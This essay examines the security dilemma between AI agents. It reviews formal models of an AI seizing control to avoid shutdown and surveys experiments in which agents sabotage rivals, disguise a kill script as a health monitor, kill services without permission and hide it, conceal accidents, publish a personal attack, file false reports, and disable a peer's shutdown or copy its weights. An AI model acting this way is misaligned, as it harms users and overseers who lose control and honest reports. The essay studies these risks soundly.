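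Copies are also likely to share errors. If one mistakes a routine security scan for an attack, others that see the scan will probably do the same. Anthropic found strong conformity in several experiments. In one, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave a branch of their code exactly the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment. Agents sharing a job queue flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million.

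Copies may also fail to restrain each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm of OpenAI agents that shared ways of breaking into systems on a message board, and reports no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the swarm. A mixed population might have included an agent that objected, but more of its members would have been strangers with reason to fear each other.

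### Who has applied the idea to AI?

Early writing on AI and the security dilemma was about states. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, Meserole (2018) argued that AI would make the United States and China more afraid of each other, because neither could tell how the other would use AI in war or how powerful the technology would become. More recent work treats the AI system itself as one of the parties, usually with humanity as the other.

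Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, model "humans" and "AIs" as two players. Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist, which gives the company, and perhaps the government, reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the two sides are probably in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best to disempower the other permanently, whatever the other does. In that case both are hostile agents, so learning more about each other's values would not bring peace.

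One proposal is to change the payoffs by giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue. No court could enforce a treaty in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, since the victim of a breach would be unable to sue. Courts could enforce many small trades, though, and the expected value of future trade would make peace worth more than victory. For example, suppose attacking a peaceful counterpart is worth 5, mutual peace 3, mutual attack 1 and being attacked while peaceful 0. If trade raises the value of mutual peace to 6, the game becomes an assurance game, in which a party does better by staying peaceful if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Neither party would then gain by attacking a peaceful counterpart, but one that sees only a 40% chance of the other staying peaceful will still attack out of fear.

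The legal argument applies less directly to two agents with different owners, because the owners can already make contracts and sue each other. But Salib and Goldstein note that if two groups in conflict each align an AI to their own narrow interests, the AIs will be in conflict too.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives a more explicit condition for peace. An AGI earns a reward r at each step while it runs, and at each step humans shut it down with probability p. It values a reward one step later at γ times as much as a reward now. It can also seize control, at a one-time cost C, after which nobody can shut it down. Cooperating forever is worth r / (1 − γ(1 − p)), and seizing control at once is worth γr / (1 − γ) − C. The incentive to confront, Δ, is the second value minus the first. Saklakov concludes that peace can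 be an equilibrium only if Δ is negative, meaning that the AGI would do worse by seizing control than by cooperating. Otherwise the humans, who know this, will try to shut it down first.

Take r = 1, γ = 0.99 and p = 1%. Cooperation is worth about 50 and seizing control is worth 99 − C, so the AGI attacks if C is below about 49. But the result depends on how the humans behave. If p is zero, cooperation is worth 100, more than seizing control can ever be. With C at 10, the AGI prefers peace as long as the risk of shutdown stays below about one in 800 per step. Saklakov calls this AGI misaligned because it has no aversion to harming people, yet in his model it attacks only because it fears shutdown. His theorem doesn't show this because he holds Δ fixed while the humans decide whether to trust the AGI, although he grants that Δ would rise if the AGI expected an attack. Humans could in theory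 prevent an attack by credibly promising never to shut the system down, but they would be giving up control of something that might be dangerous for other reasons.

Two further assumptions limit how far the condition applies to agents that doubt each other. Saklakov assumes that an attack always succeeds. If failure led to shutdown, the AGI in the example would need at least a 52% chance of success to attack, even at a cost of only 1. He also assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, which removes the uncertainty about values that causes a security dilemma. In his conclusion he recognises that humans might shut down an aligned AGI out of mistaken suspicion, but the theorem does not cover that case.

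He conjectures that if even one of several AIs has nothing to lose by seizing power, all of them may be drawn into conflict. That seems too strong as a general rule, since peace can survive some hostile agents when no benign agent is very nervous. The conjecture is more plausible if a single attacker can do overwhelming damage, since the other agents would then need to be nearly certain that no one will attack.

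Little research so far examines the security dilemma between AI agents themselves. Hammond and colleagues catalogue a broad range of risks but do not model mutual fear. *AI Arms and Influence (2026)* studies language models in simulated nuclear crises, where they act for states rather than to protect access and interests of their own. Anthropic's test is closer to real agents' working conditions, but it set copies of one company's models against each other and gave them goals that really did conflict. The nearest match is *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs (2026)*, in which language-model agents play a repeated security dilemma game, with variations that add a third player, fix the number of rounds or let the players talk.

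## Do AI agents misread each other and escalate in experiments?

Language-model agents often turn on each other in experiments that allow it, but the reason is harder to determine. An agent may attack because it mistakes a harmless counterpart for a hostile one, as in the spiral model, or because the counterpart is in the way of something it wants. These motives look alike to an observer, so an experiment is good evidence of misreading only if the researchers know what each agent was trying to do.

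### Three copies of Claude and one program

Anthropic wrote the instructions for every agent in its test of incompatible goals, so it knew what each had been told to do. It modelled the test on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of Claude were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language (Rust, Go and TypeScript in one episode). They worked from separate computers, and the program ran on a fourth. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

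An agent that deployed its Rust version could soon find a Go version running in its place. It could not tell from this alone whether a saboteur or a colleague with different orders was responsible. All the models quickly assumed sabotage, and the agents began protecting their own work by disabling everyone else's. They used increasingly aggressive methods, including automatically shutting down one another's programs, closing one another's accounts and disguising code as a rival's. An agent that writes a script to protect its version by stopping all the others sees the script as a defence, but the other agents see it as an attack, much as Britain and Germany viewed the British navy before 1914.

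Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. An episode ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to a settlement. The rest were still unresolved when time ran out. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models ended by force or remained unresolved, with dozens in the unresolved group. Opus 4.8 and the more capable Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, or about 118 of 120.

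Mythos 5 was not peaceful throughout that 98% of its episodes, though. Its copies began with the same false suspicion as the others, and in some episodes one copy of Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 locked the other two out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. These reversals are the most encouraging part of the results, because giving up a winning position suggests that the agent preferred peace to victory once it understood the situation. But the outcome depended on the winner's goodwill. Anthropic warns that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can use force more quickly.

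In many of the truces, agents realized that their rivals had conflicting orders and meant no harm. They left apologies, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to decide. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly.

The suspicion was false, but the agents' goals did conflict. They could not all have their language in the finished program, so at least two had to fail, and learning the truth did not change that. Some agents considered force even though they did not believe anyone was malicious. A copy of Mythos Preview noted that revoking the others' access was "potentially harmful to real colleagues" and weighed this against an endless contest that would make the program unusable. If endless sabotage was the worst result for everyone, the agents were playing something close to Chicken, where somebody has to yield. This fits the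 episodes that ended in passivity.

Copies of Mythos 5 sometimes agreed instead to let a performance contest between the versions decide who should yield. The Rust copy looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The agents ended the conflict among themselves, with the losers accepting the result and abandoning what their users had asked for.

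Anthropic suspects two causes. The first is that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents might be trying to do, which resembles the failure of empathy that Jervis described in governments. The second is autonomy, since the independence that lets an agent finish a long task unsupervised also lets it keep fighting when it should stop and ask.

Anthropic describes no comparison episodes in which the three tasks were compatible or the agents knew about each other from the start, so its results can't show how much of the fighting came from misreading and how much from conflicting orders. Another Anthropic experiment suggests that agents' behaviour depends heavily on whether they see a shared interest. Three to eight agents competed as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third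 round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list.

### Taking what another program is using

The turf war might have been specific to Claude or to an unusual task. In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models from six developers on 268 jobs that each needed something another program was already using, such as disk space, a network port or a meeting room. Before accepting a case, they checked that the job failed while the other program held the resource and succeeded once that program released it.

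The agents could shut down the other program but did not have permission to. Xie and colleagues thought an ideal agent would look for a workaround and, if it found none, explain the problem and let the user decide. In 44.5% of runs, the agent instead finished its job and left the other program broken. One agent, told to start training an AI model, found that a live service was using the chip it needed. It killed the service and reported only that training was running. Another cancelled a team's regular meeting to free a room for clients.

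In nearly a third of these takeovers, or about one run in seven overall, the agent mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it in its final message. Telling agents not to affect existing tasks made takeovers less common but did not eliminate them.

The agents took the resource because they needed it, not out of fear, since the program on the other side could not strike back. Even so, an agent whose work suddenly disappears could well be right to conclude that another agent removed it on purpose, since Xie and colleagues found deliberate interference in 57.1% of runs. It would be a mistake to infer a wish to do harm, because the agent that killed the service wanted the chip, and nothing in its behaviour suggests a grudge against the service's users. But if it doesn't report what it did, its victims have no innocent explanation to consider.

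These figures don't show how often agents clash in ordinary use, because the researchers built every case to contain a conflict and the agents could act without a person's approval.

### Attacking in the first round

An experiment on fear needs a counterpart that can attack. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Oxford researcher Maxim Chupilkin has two agents running on the same model choose in each round whether to attack or do nothing, without seeing the other's choice. Any attack ends the game. Otherwise it stops after ten rounds, but the agents don't know that. Their instructions rank the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, without numerical payoffs.

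Chupilkin ran this basic game and each of its three variations 20 times with each of four models, for 320 games in all. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in war. The rates for individual models are calculated from the averages and differences he reports.

| Model | Basic game | Three agents | Known to last ten rounds | Messages allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
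| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Results varied at least as much between models as between versions of the game. In the basic game, GPT-5 went to war almost every time and Anthropic's Sonnet never did.

Of the 52 wars in the basic game, 51 began in the first round, before either side had any moves to react to, so they did not result from a spiral. They were pre-emptive attacks based on the model's assumptions about a stranger. A spiral of precautions could not have developed anyway, because the agents had no way to arm, defend themselves or test the other side.

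The first-round attacks don't prove that the agents were afraid either, because greed and fear lead to the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5 gave both reasons in one sentence of its written reasoning, saying that attacking would bring its best outcome if the others held back and avoid its worst if they attacked.

Repetition gives an agent a reason to hold back, because attacking ends the game and forfeits any future rounds of peace. Suppose each round of peace is worth 3, a lone attack 5, a mutual attack 1 and being attacked while peaceful 0, and nothing follows the end of the game. Suppose also that the counterpart will either attack at once or never. An agent that expects ten rounds should then hold back even if it sees only a 4% chance that its counterpart is peaceful. If it expects two rounds, it needs a 50% chance. With payoffs like these, GPT-5's attacks would make sense only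 if it expected a short game or very little restraint from its counterpart. Chupilkin deliberately gave the models no payoff numbers, partly because numbers might have encouraged them to do arithmetic, so nobody can tell whether the attacks were mistakes.

He also sorted the reasons the agents wrote down. In the basic game, 51% of the entries favoured cooperation because the game might continue, and 28% favoured striking as a precaution. These figures make the agents look more cooperative than they were, because a peaceful game produced twenty entries while a game with a first-round war produced only two. About 84% of the entries therefore came from the 28 games without a war.

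Adding a third agent raised the war rate to 81.3%. Some increase was inevitable, because one attacker is enough to start a war and there were more agents. But each agent was also more likely to attack, with 149 of 240 agents (62%) attacking in the three-agent game compared with 79 of 160 (49%) in the basic game. Chupilkin thinks restraint becomes harder when an agent has to trust more than one other.

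When the agents knew that the game would last ten rounds, every game ended in war, even with Sonnet. The usual explanation is that both sides attack in the tenth round because no later rounds remain to protect. If that is certain, restraint in the ninth round gains nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In 60 of the 80 games, at least one agent attacked in the first round. Agents on a job with a fixed end date may face a similar temptation.

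Allowing messages reduced the war rate to 42.5%. Each agent sent its message along with its choice, and its counterpart could read the message only in the next round. First-round wars still fell from 51 to 33, so the prospect of talking must have made the difference, rather than any reassurance in the messages. After the first round, almost every surviving game stayed peaceful with or without messages, so what the messages said could have had almost no effect.

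Messages also reduced mutual attacks from 27 to 7, while games in which one agent attacked a peaceful counterpart rose slightly from 25 to 27. More agents were willing to trust, but about as many as before were attacked when they did.

### Accidents in simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran longer contests in which agents could see each other's moves and misread them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 crises. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. Every turn, each side forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose one of thirty actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention, and both sides moved simultaneously.

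Payne also built in accidents. When a side chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more severe one. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

This is the clearest test of misreading so far, because Payne knew which escalations were accidental. The opponents read these accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude's announcements were unreliable and attributed this to a consistent bias towards escalation. After another, Gemini concluded that Claude was "willing to shatter international norms".

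The instructions invited the side that had the accident to consider explaining it, but no model ever did. Some saw an advantage in keeping quiet. Gemini reasoned that an accident had made it look more reckless than it was, and that it could use this impression to hold on to its gains. An explanation might not have worked, because an aggressor could claim an accident just as easily.

Payne blames the fundamental attribution error, the human habit of explaining other people's actions by their character instead of their circumstances. This is slightly unfair to the models, because an opponent that saw Claude go further than it had announced had good reason to suspect intent. When Claude chose an action in the middle range of severity, it exceeded what it had announced 70% of the time, and it explained some of these moves as strategy. The opponent still should have considered an accident, since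 accidents happened in most games.

All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action that an accident raised to the maximum.

The models' forecasts of each other erred in both directions. Gemini tended to expect more aggression than it met, the kind of mistake that feeds a spiral. GPT-5.2 tended to expect less than it met, like the trusting government in the deterrence model, and its opponents took advantage. In games without a deadline, it usually did what it had announced, showed restraint, and lost all four of its games against the other two models. When it played itself in a crisis over alliances, neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, and the game lasted the full 40 turns. In the same scenario, the game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against major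 cities and ended after 16 turns.

Recognising a spiral did not always stop it. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike, called this a security dilemma, and stepped back. The spiral in another game was not a blunder, in Van Evera's terms. Claude described "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then chose a campaign of multiple nuclear strikes, because backing down would show its rivals that pressure worked.

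Eight of the thirty options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender, and no model used any of them in about 650 choices. The mildest action any model took was returning forces to where they had started, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne finds these results puzzling and somewhat alarming.

The rules are part of the reason. The side that acted more forcefully took territory from the other, and enough territory won the game, so conceding usually meant losing and gained nothing. The briefings also discouraged conceding. In one scenario, leaders were told that they would lose their allies if they backed down. In another, they were told that the enemy might launch a nuclear attack within hours and that the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Leaders also read intelligence reports describing their opponent as erratic or obsessed with image, and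 one side in every game had the role of aggressor. So when an agent feared its opponent, the fear came mostly from what Payne had told it.

Payne replies that the briefings cannot have dictated the results, because the three models behaved very differently under the same briefings. That is a good answer where the models differed, but all three refused to concede, and the briefings could easily explain that.

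Deadlines had an effect similar to the known ending in Chupilkin's game. GPT-5.2 won none of its games against other models without a deadline and 75% of those with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. The scenarios with deadlines also tended to have higher stakes, such as the survival of the government, so Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects.

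Models from the same companies behaved in almost opposite ways in the two studies. Sonnet was the most peaceful model in Chupilkin's game, but Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games in Payne's tournament. GPT-5 was the most warlike in Chupilkin's game, while GPT-5.2 was the most restrained in Payne's until a deadline approached. Differences between model versions may explain some of this. Even so, a model's conduct in one game is a poor guide to its conduct in another, so an agent can't safely judge a counterpart by its developer.

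### Earlier war games and single decisions

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had one model at a time play all eight nations in a simulated world for 14 days, choosing from 27 kinds of action. The models they tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old. Every model escalated at first, including from a neutral start, and the agents tended to build up arms against each other. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were still more common than escalation in these simulations, but most of the models produced rare outbreaks of violence or nuclear use.

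Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reused this design with one small model, Mistral 7B, to test whether simple changes could reduce escalation. Giving the model a summary of escalation research in about 50 words, including a reminder that adversaries may see offensive capabilities as threatening, lowered the average escalation score by only 8%. Asking it to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting lowered the score by 57%, and nuclear actions disappeared. Reducing the randomness of its answers lowered the score by up to 48%.

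Reminding a model of the security dilemma seems to help much less than making it think about how to avoid it. The evidence is thin, with ten runs per condition and a single model that had little safety training. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals. This matters because restraint is a poor policy against an opponent that exploits it, as GPT-5.2's losses in Payne's tournament show.

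Other researchers have asked models for a single decision, with no opponent. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times. In the crisis scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Every model chose actual use in less than 2% of its answers.

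Payne's games are hard to reconcile with that restraint. They averaged about 16 turns, in which the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one, but 95% did. The scenarios differed, but the rest of the difference is probably because Payne's models faced an opponent that hit back, rules that rewarded force and, in many games, a deadline.

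The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% of them a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Even an agent that knew such a counterpart's values perfectly would have trouble predicting it, because the same model may respond differently to the same situation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese instead of English. Payne ran all his games in English.

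One small result from Jensen and colleagues is more hopeful. Two of the models refused to cooperate on arms control about 70% of the time, which looks like distrust. But when the researchers repeated a sample of these questions and let the models propose something else, 14 of 24 answers rejected both options, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. A benign agent that doubts its counterpart would want the same thing, but experiments that offer only attack or restraint, or only signing or refusing, miss this preference.

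### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments brings together agents with different values. Anthropic and Chupilkin set copies of the same model against each other. Payne matched models from three developers, but he gave each a fictional leader to play, with a prewritten biography and concerns.

According to Euronews' *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* (2026), the American company Emergence AI ran five simulated societies of ten agents each for just over two weeks to see how agents behave over long periods without human interference. One society combined models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Theft and intimidation occurred in some of the societies, but this behaviour doesn't show whether the agents misjudged each other or simply took what they wanted.

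The experiments also don't reproduce the situation at the centre of the spiral model, where two agents could both get what they want but each can protect itself only in ways that alarm the other. Anthropic's agents had defences that also worked as attacks, but their goals clashed. Chupilkin's agents had no defences. Payne's agents could alarm each other in many ways, but they were fighting over territory that only one side could win.

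Researchers also haven't tracked suspicion closely enough to tell justified fear from mistaken fear. Payne asked his agents to forecast the other side's next action, but not to estimate how likely it was that the other side only wanted to be safe. Without that estimate before and after each move, nobody can check whether an agent's suspicion grows as much as the evidence warrants, as in Kydd's model, or more, as Jervis believed it does in governments.

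Few of these studies include a human comparison group, so it is unclear whether people with the same instructions would have done better. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did make the comparison, using a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts and that changes to the scenario affected the models' answers.

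The lack of real differences in values matters most, because the truces in Anthropic's test depended on it. Once the copies of Claude understood that only their orders conflicted, they could apologise and ask a person to choose between the orders. Two agents from rival developers might explain themselves just as fully and discover that they want different things, and there might be no person whose decision both would accept.

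## Does a defensive move against a suspect agent look like an attack?

An agent under suspicion usually knows less about its rivals than the copies of Claude did when they called a truce in Anthropic's test. It finds that a password no longer works, or that a colleague has stopped sharing files, and has to guess why. A defensive move looks like an attack if a hostile agent would have done the same thing, and it is dangerous if it leaves the target less able to protect itself.

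An intervention is an action one agent takes to limit, report, stop or alter another agent it suspects. The table ranks four interventions and two milder moves from least to most like an attack.

| Move | What the target can observe | What a hostile agent might do that looks the same | How far the target's safety falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing or guarding one's own work | Shared files become private or read-only | Secure its own position before striking | Hardly at all, unless the target depends on the work |
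| Asking the other agent | A question about its orders or actions | Probe for weaknesses | Slightly, if the answer gives something away |
| Reporting it to a human | Often nothing until the human acts | File a false report to remove a rival | Anywhere from not at all to completely, depending on the human |
| Revoking its access | Commands fail and keys stop working | Lock it out before taking over | A great deal, until somebody restores access |
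| Stopping it | Nothing, though its owner and other agents may notice | Remove an obstacle | Completely, until somebody restarts it |
| Altering it | Perhaps nothing, before or after | Take control of it | Completely, and perhaps for good, since the altered agent may not want its old goals back |

### What a lockout should tell the target

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the amount by which a move should raise the target's suspicion. Let h be the target's estimate of the chance that the intervener is hostile. Let a be the probability that a hostile agent would make the move, and b the probability that a benign agent would. After seeing the move, the target should put the chance of hostility at

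ha / (ha + (1 − h)b)

Suppose the target thinks the intervener is 10% likely to be hostile, and then finds itself locked out. It believes a hostile agent would lock it out with probability 0.8 and a frightened benign one with probability 0.3. Out of 1,000 such interveners, 80 of the 100 hostile ones and 270 of the 900 benign ones would use a lockout. So 80 of the 350 lockouts, or about 23%, come from hostile agents.

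If we assume for simplicity that a benign intervener does nothing more after the lockout, the target sees a 77% chance that the intervener will show restraint from now on. This is above the target's trust threshold of two thirds, so the target holds back.

Suppose the target makes Dean Acheson's mistake and forgets that it may itself look threatening. It sees no reason for a benign agent to lock it out, so it puts the probability that one would at 0.05. It then expects lockouts from only 45 of the 900 benign interveners, compared with 80 from hostile ones, and concludes that a lockout is 64% likely to be hostile (80 of 125). The target fights back, and a benign intervener will probably take this as proof that its suspicion was right.

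Whether a defensive move looks like an attack depends on how many times more likely a hostile agent is to make it than a benign one. A target with these starting beliefs can tolerate a ratio of up to 4.5. In this case the ratio is 2.7 if the target takes into account how it looks to others and 16 if it doesn't. For guarding one's own files, the ratio should be close to 1, because almost any careful agent does it.

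Even if an agent remembers how its defensive move looks to the target, the target may not stay peaceful. The next table changes one assumption at a time, using the payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 from the earlier examples.

| Change to the example | Chance the intervener is hostile | Chance of restraint from now on | Trust threshold | Target's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 77% | 67% | Holds back |
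| The target forgets that it may look threatening | 64% | 36% | 67% | Fights |
| It starts out 20% suspicious instead of 10% | 40% | 60% | 67% | Fights |
| A benign intervener strikes again one time in five | 23% | 62% | 67% | Fights |
| The lockout leaves it defenceless, so that a further attack would cost it more (−2 instead of 0) | 23% | 77% | 80% | Fights |

In the last case the target judges the intervener as favourably as in the first, but being wrong would now do too much harm for the target to take the risk.

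### Guarding and asking

Even a mild defensive move can provoke a hostile response. In February 2026 an AI agent submitted a small code improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain it, closed the submission. The agent lost only that contribution. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes how it then researched his personal details and published an attack on him. It wrote that he had closed the submission because he felt threatened by AI, although it also knew that he had decided not to accept contributions from AI agents. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, reported that the agent appeared to be running on OpenClaw, a program that gives AI agents broad permissions on their owners' behalf. One incident cannot show how common such reactions are, but it shows that a mild move calms only a target that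 reasons well.

Questioning a suspect agent takes nothing from it, but the way the question is asked can make it look like an attack. *POIROT* (2026) describes a system in which agents look for the cause of a failure by listing suspicious behaviour, including their own, then questioning one another before a final vote. A server tells each questioned agent that a peer is consulting it as part of an investigation. The questioner in *Who's the Mole?* (2025) instead uses indirect prompts modelled on the Reid Technique, a police interrogation method, to pressure an agent without openly confronting it. A hostile agent looking for weaknesses would also hide its purpose, so a target that notices the concealment has reason to worry.

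Agents rarely ask a suspect agent to own up, at least when they have orders to work alone. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put three agents in a chat with a fourth member that sent scripted messages. Each agent had a coding task that nobody could complete honestly, because one of the tests contradicted the instructions. In 140 of the teams, the scripted member announced that it had faked its result and that everyone did the same. Of the 420 agents in these teams, 332 read the confession, but only two urged the scripted member to own up.

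Many agents told their user about the cheating. The two Claude models mentioned it in 87% to 97% of their final reports, and the five models from other developers did so in 0% to 20%. The agents' instructions forbade them to discuss their tasks with each other, which may explain why they did not speak to the cheat directly. A real peer in the cheat's position would have heard nothing until a human acted.

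### Looking for oneself

An agent that doesn't trust the answers may want to inspect the other's files or logs. Governments face the same choice when they hack one another, and Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) is the closest study of what follows. Buchanan, an American scholar of cybersecurity, makes three arguments:

- A government that wants to be able to attack a network has to break in long beforehand to study it and build tools that will work there. It may do this only as a contingency.
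- Governments also break in purely to defend themselves, because a defender who knows an attacker's plans and tools can block them.
- Any intrusion into an important network is threatening, since whoever is inside to watch can usually also do damage. The attacks that wiped computers at Sony and the oil company Aramco needed no more access than a defensive intrusion does.

One of his examples comes from documents that Edward Snowden leaked. To stop a group of Chinese hackers, the US National Security Agency (NSA) broke into five of the computers they worked from. It found the source code of their tools and their future targets, including White House officials, and it used this kind of knowledge to protect American networks. But anyone in China who found the intrusion would have seen American spies inside Chinese computers, with no way to know that they had come for defensive reasons.

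The same software can be used for both spying and attack, according to an ISSF scholarly roundtable on Ben Buchanan's book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. Intentions can also change overnight, according to the Modern War Institute's review of the book. An intruder with defensive aims today may therefore already have everything it needs to attack tomorrow.

Buchanan expects a government that discovers an intruder in its network to be influenced by how much it trusts the intruder's country, how critical the network is, and how threatening it considers intrusions in general. These correspond roughly to the three quantities in the lockout example: the target's starting suspicion, its loss of safety, and its view of how often benign agents do such things. Governments seem to make the same mistake as the forgetful target about how often benign agents do such things. As Lawfare, a national security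 site, summarizes it, governments break into foreign networks whenever they can but still treat break-ins to their own as threats.

Late in life, Jervis returned to this problem with Jason Healey and Divyam Nandrajog, collecting 48 propositions about cyber conflict. These include the ideas that offence and defence are similar and that signalling intent is difficult. Lohn (2025) reviews the propositions in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* and concludes that AI will help attackers in some respects and defenders in others.

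Buchanan also explains why such discoveries don't always lead to conflict. Posting soldiers on a rival's soil to watch for an invasion would itself be an invasion, but all governments spy and know that others do. AI agents have no such custom, so an agent that finds another reading its files can't assume this is normal. On a shared server, the permission that lets the other agent read the files may also let it delete them.

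### Reports as weapons

What a report implies about the accuser depends on who gains from reporting. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, the accusation was true, and most of the agents that made it came from the two models that never cheated. An agent that learned of such a report should therefore have concluded that the accuser was probably honest.

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found conditions in which the opposite is closer to the truth. They ran three simulations, in which agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots or shared a fishery. Half the agents in each were "bad", and some of these came from a model trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and a single report removed the accused.

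In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the specially trained bad agents filed many false reports, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. Only bad agents wrote in their reasoning that reports could eliminate competitors, although nobody had trained them to think this. In the fishery, the same kind of agent mostly reported accurately. Ye and Steinhardt explain that agents in marketing benefit from the removal of any competitor, while agents in a fishery benefit from removing those who overfish.

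They then tried making false reports less useful. Having a small model check each report helped in every setting, but a liar could simply try again. Removing anyone whose report failed the check deterred liars and also punished honest mistakes. Their most reliable design gave each reporter a reputation. It starts at two thirds, and with v upheld and f rejected reports a simple version sets it at

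(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

In the basic version, three false reports lower an agent's reputation to one third. A patient liar could keep its reputation up by mixing in true reports, so the improved version makes each false report count for more than the one before. If the first counts as three reports, the second as six and the third as nine, reputation falls to one third after one false report, one sixth after two and below 10% after three. This design came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. It also reassures the agents being reported, because a hostile agent gains less from reporting when the system soon ignores liars.

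An agent that learns of a report against it also has more reason to suspect that a rival made it if benign agents rarely report, and training can change how often they do. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), agents trained on rewards shared by their whole group still refused to join an attack, but the share of test runs in which any of them reported the problem to humans fell from 77% to zero.

### Locking out, stopping and altering

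Given the lockouts in Anthropic's test, a target would be wrong to assume that a benign agent has a 0.05 probability of locking it out. Moves that look innocent may also be hostile. One copy in the same test planned to give a harmless name to the script it used to kill its rivals' programs, with a comment reminding itself to "pretend to be a system health monitor". If attackers do this often, agents will have reason to distrust real health monitors.

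How a lockout is imposed may affect the target as much as its consequences do. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents sharing a resource voted on rules that software then carried out. When the ballot displayed the victim, approval was 51.9 percentage points lower for a rule that removed an agent than for one that protected it. Postponing the removal shrank this gap by 84%. When researchers explicitly told voters that a delayed rule would remove a named agent, 32.6% still approved, compared with 8.3% when the ballot displayed the removal itself. An agent may therefore accept a standing rule that will later remove its access, though it would resist the same loss today. A hostile agent could exploit this by proposing such a rule.

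An agent that has been stopped cannot fight back, but other agents may do so on its behalf. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each knew about past dealings with another model and had a task that could lead to that model's shutdown. All eight sometimes protected the other model, for example by disabling the shutdown process or copying its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another machine. They did this even for models they recognised as uncooperative, and in up to 99% of cases for more cooperative ones.

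Researchers disagree about how much such behaviour depends on the instructions. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind traced earlier cases of models resisting their own shutdown largely to prompts that stressed the importance of their goals. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the peer study, told Fortune that the study's prompts never mentioned protecting a peer. If models also protect peers from other AI agents, an agent that stops a suspect could turn bystanders into opponents.

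*Who's the Mole?* offers two ways to handle a suspected saboteur. One removes it from the group. The other sends it messages written from the client's point of view, repeating its proper role and task until it cooperates. The second method can look gentle because it keeps a useful worker, and it needs no access to the agent's settings. But a hijacker would also pose as the client and redefine the agent's task, so a careful agent should resist both the correction and the hijacking.

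### Do accused agents fight back?

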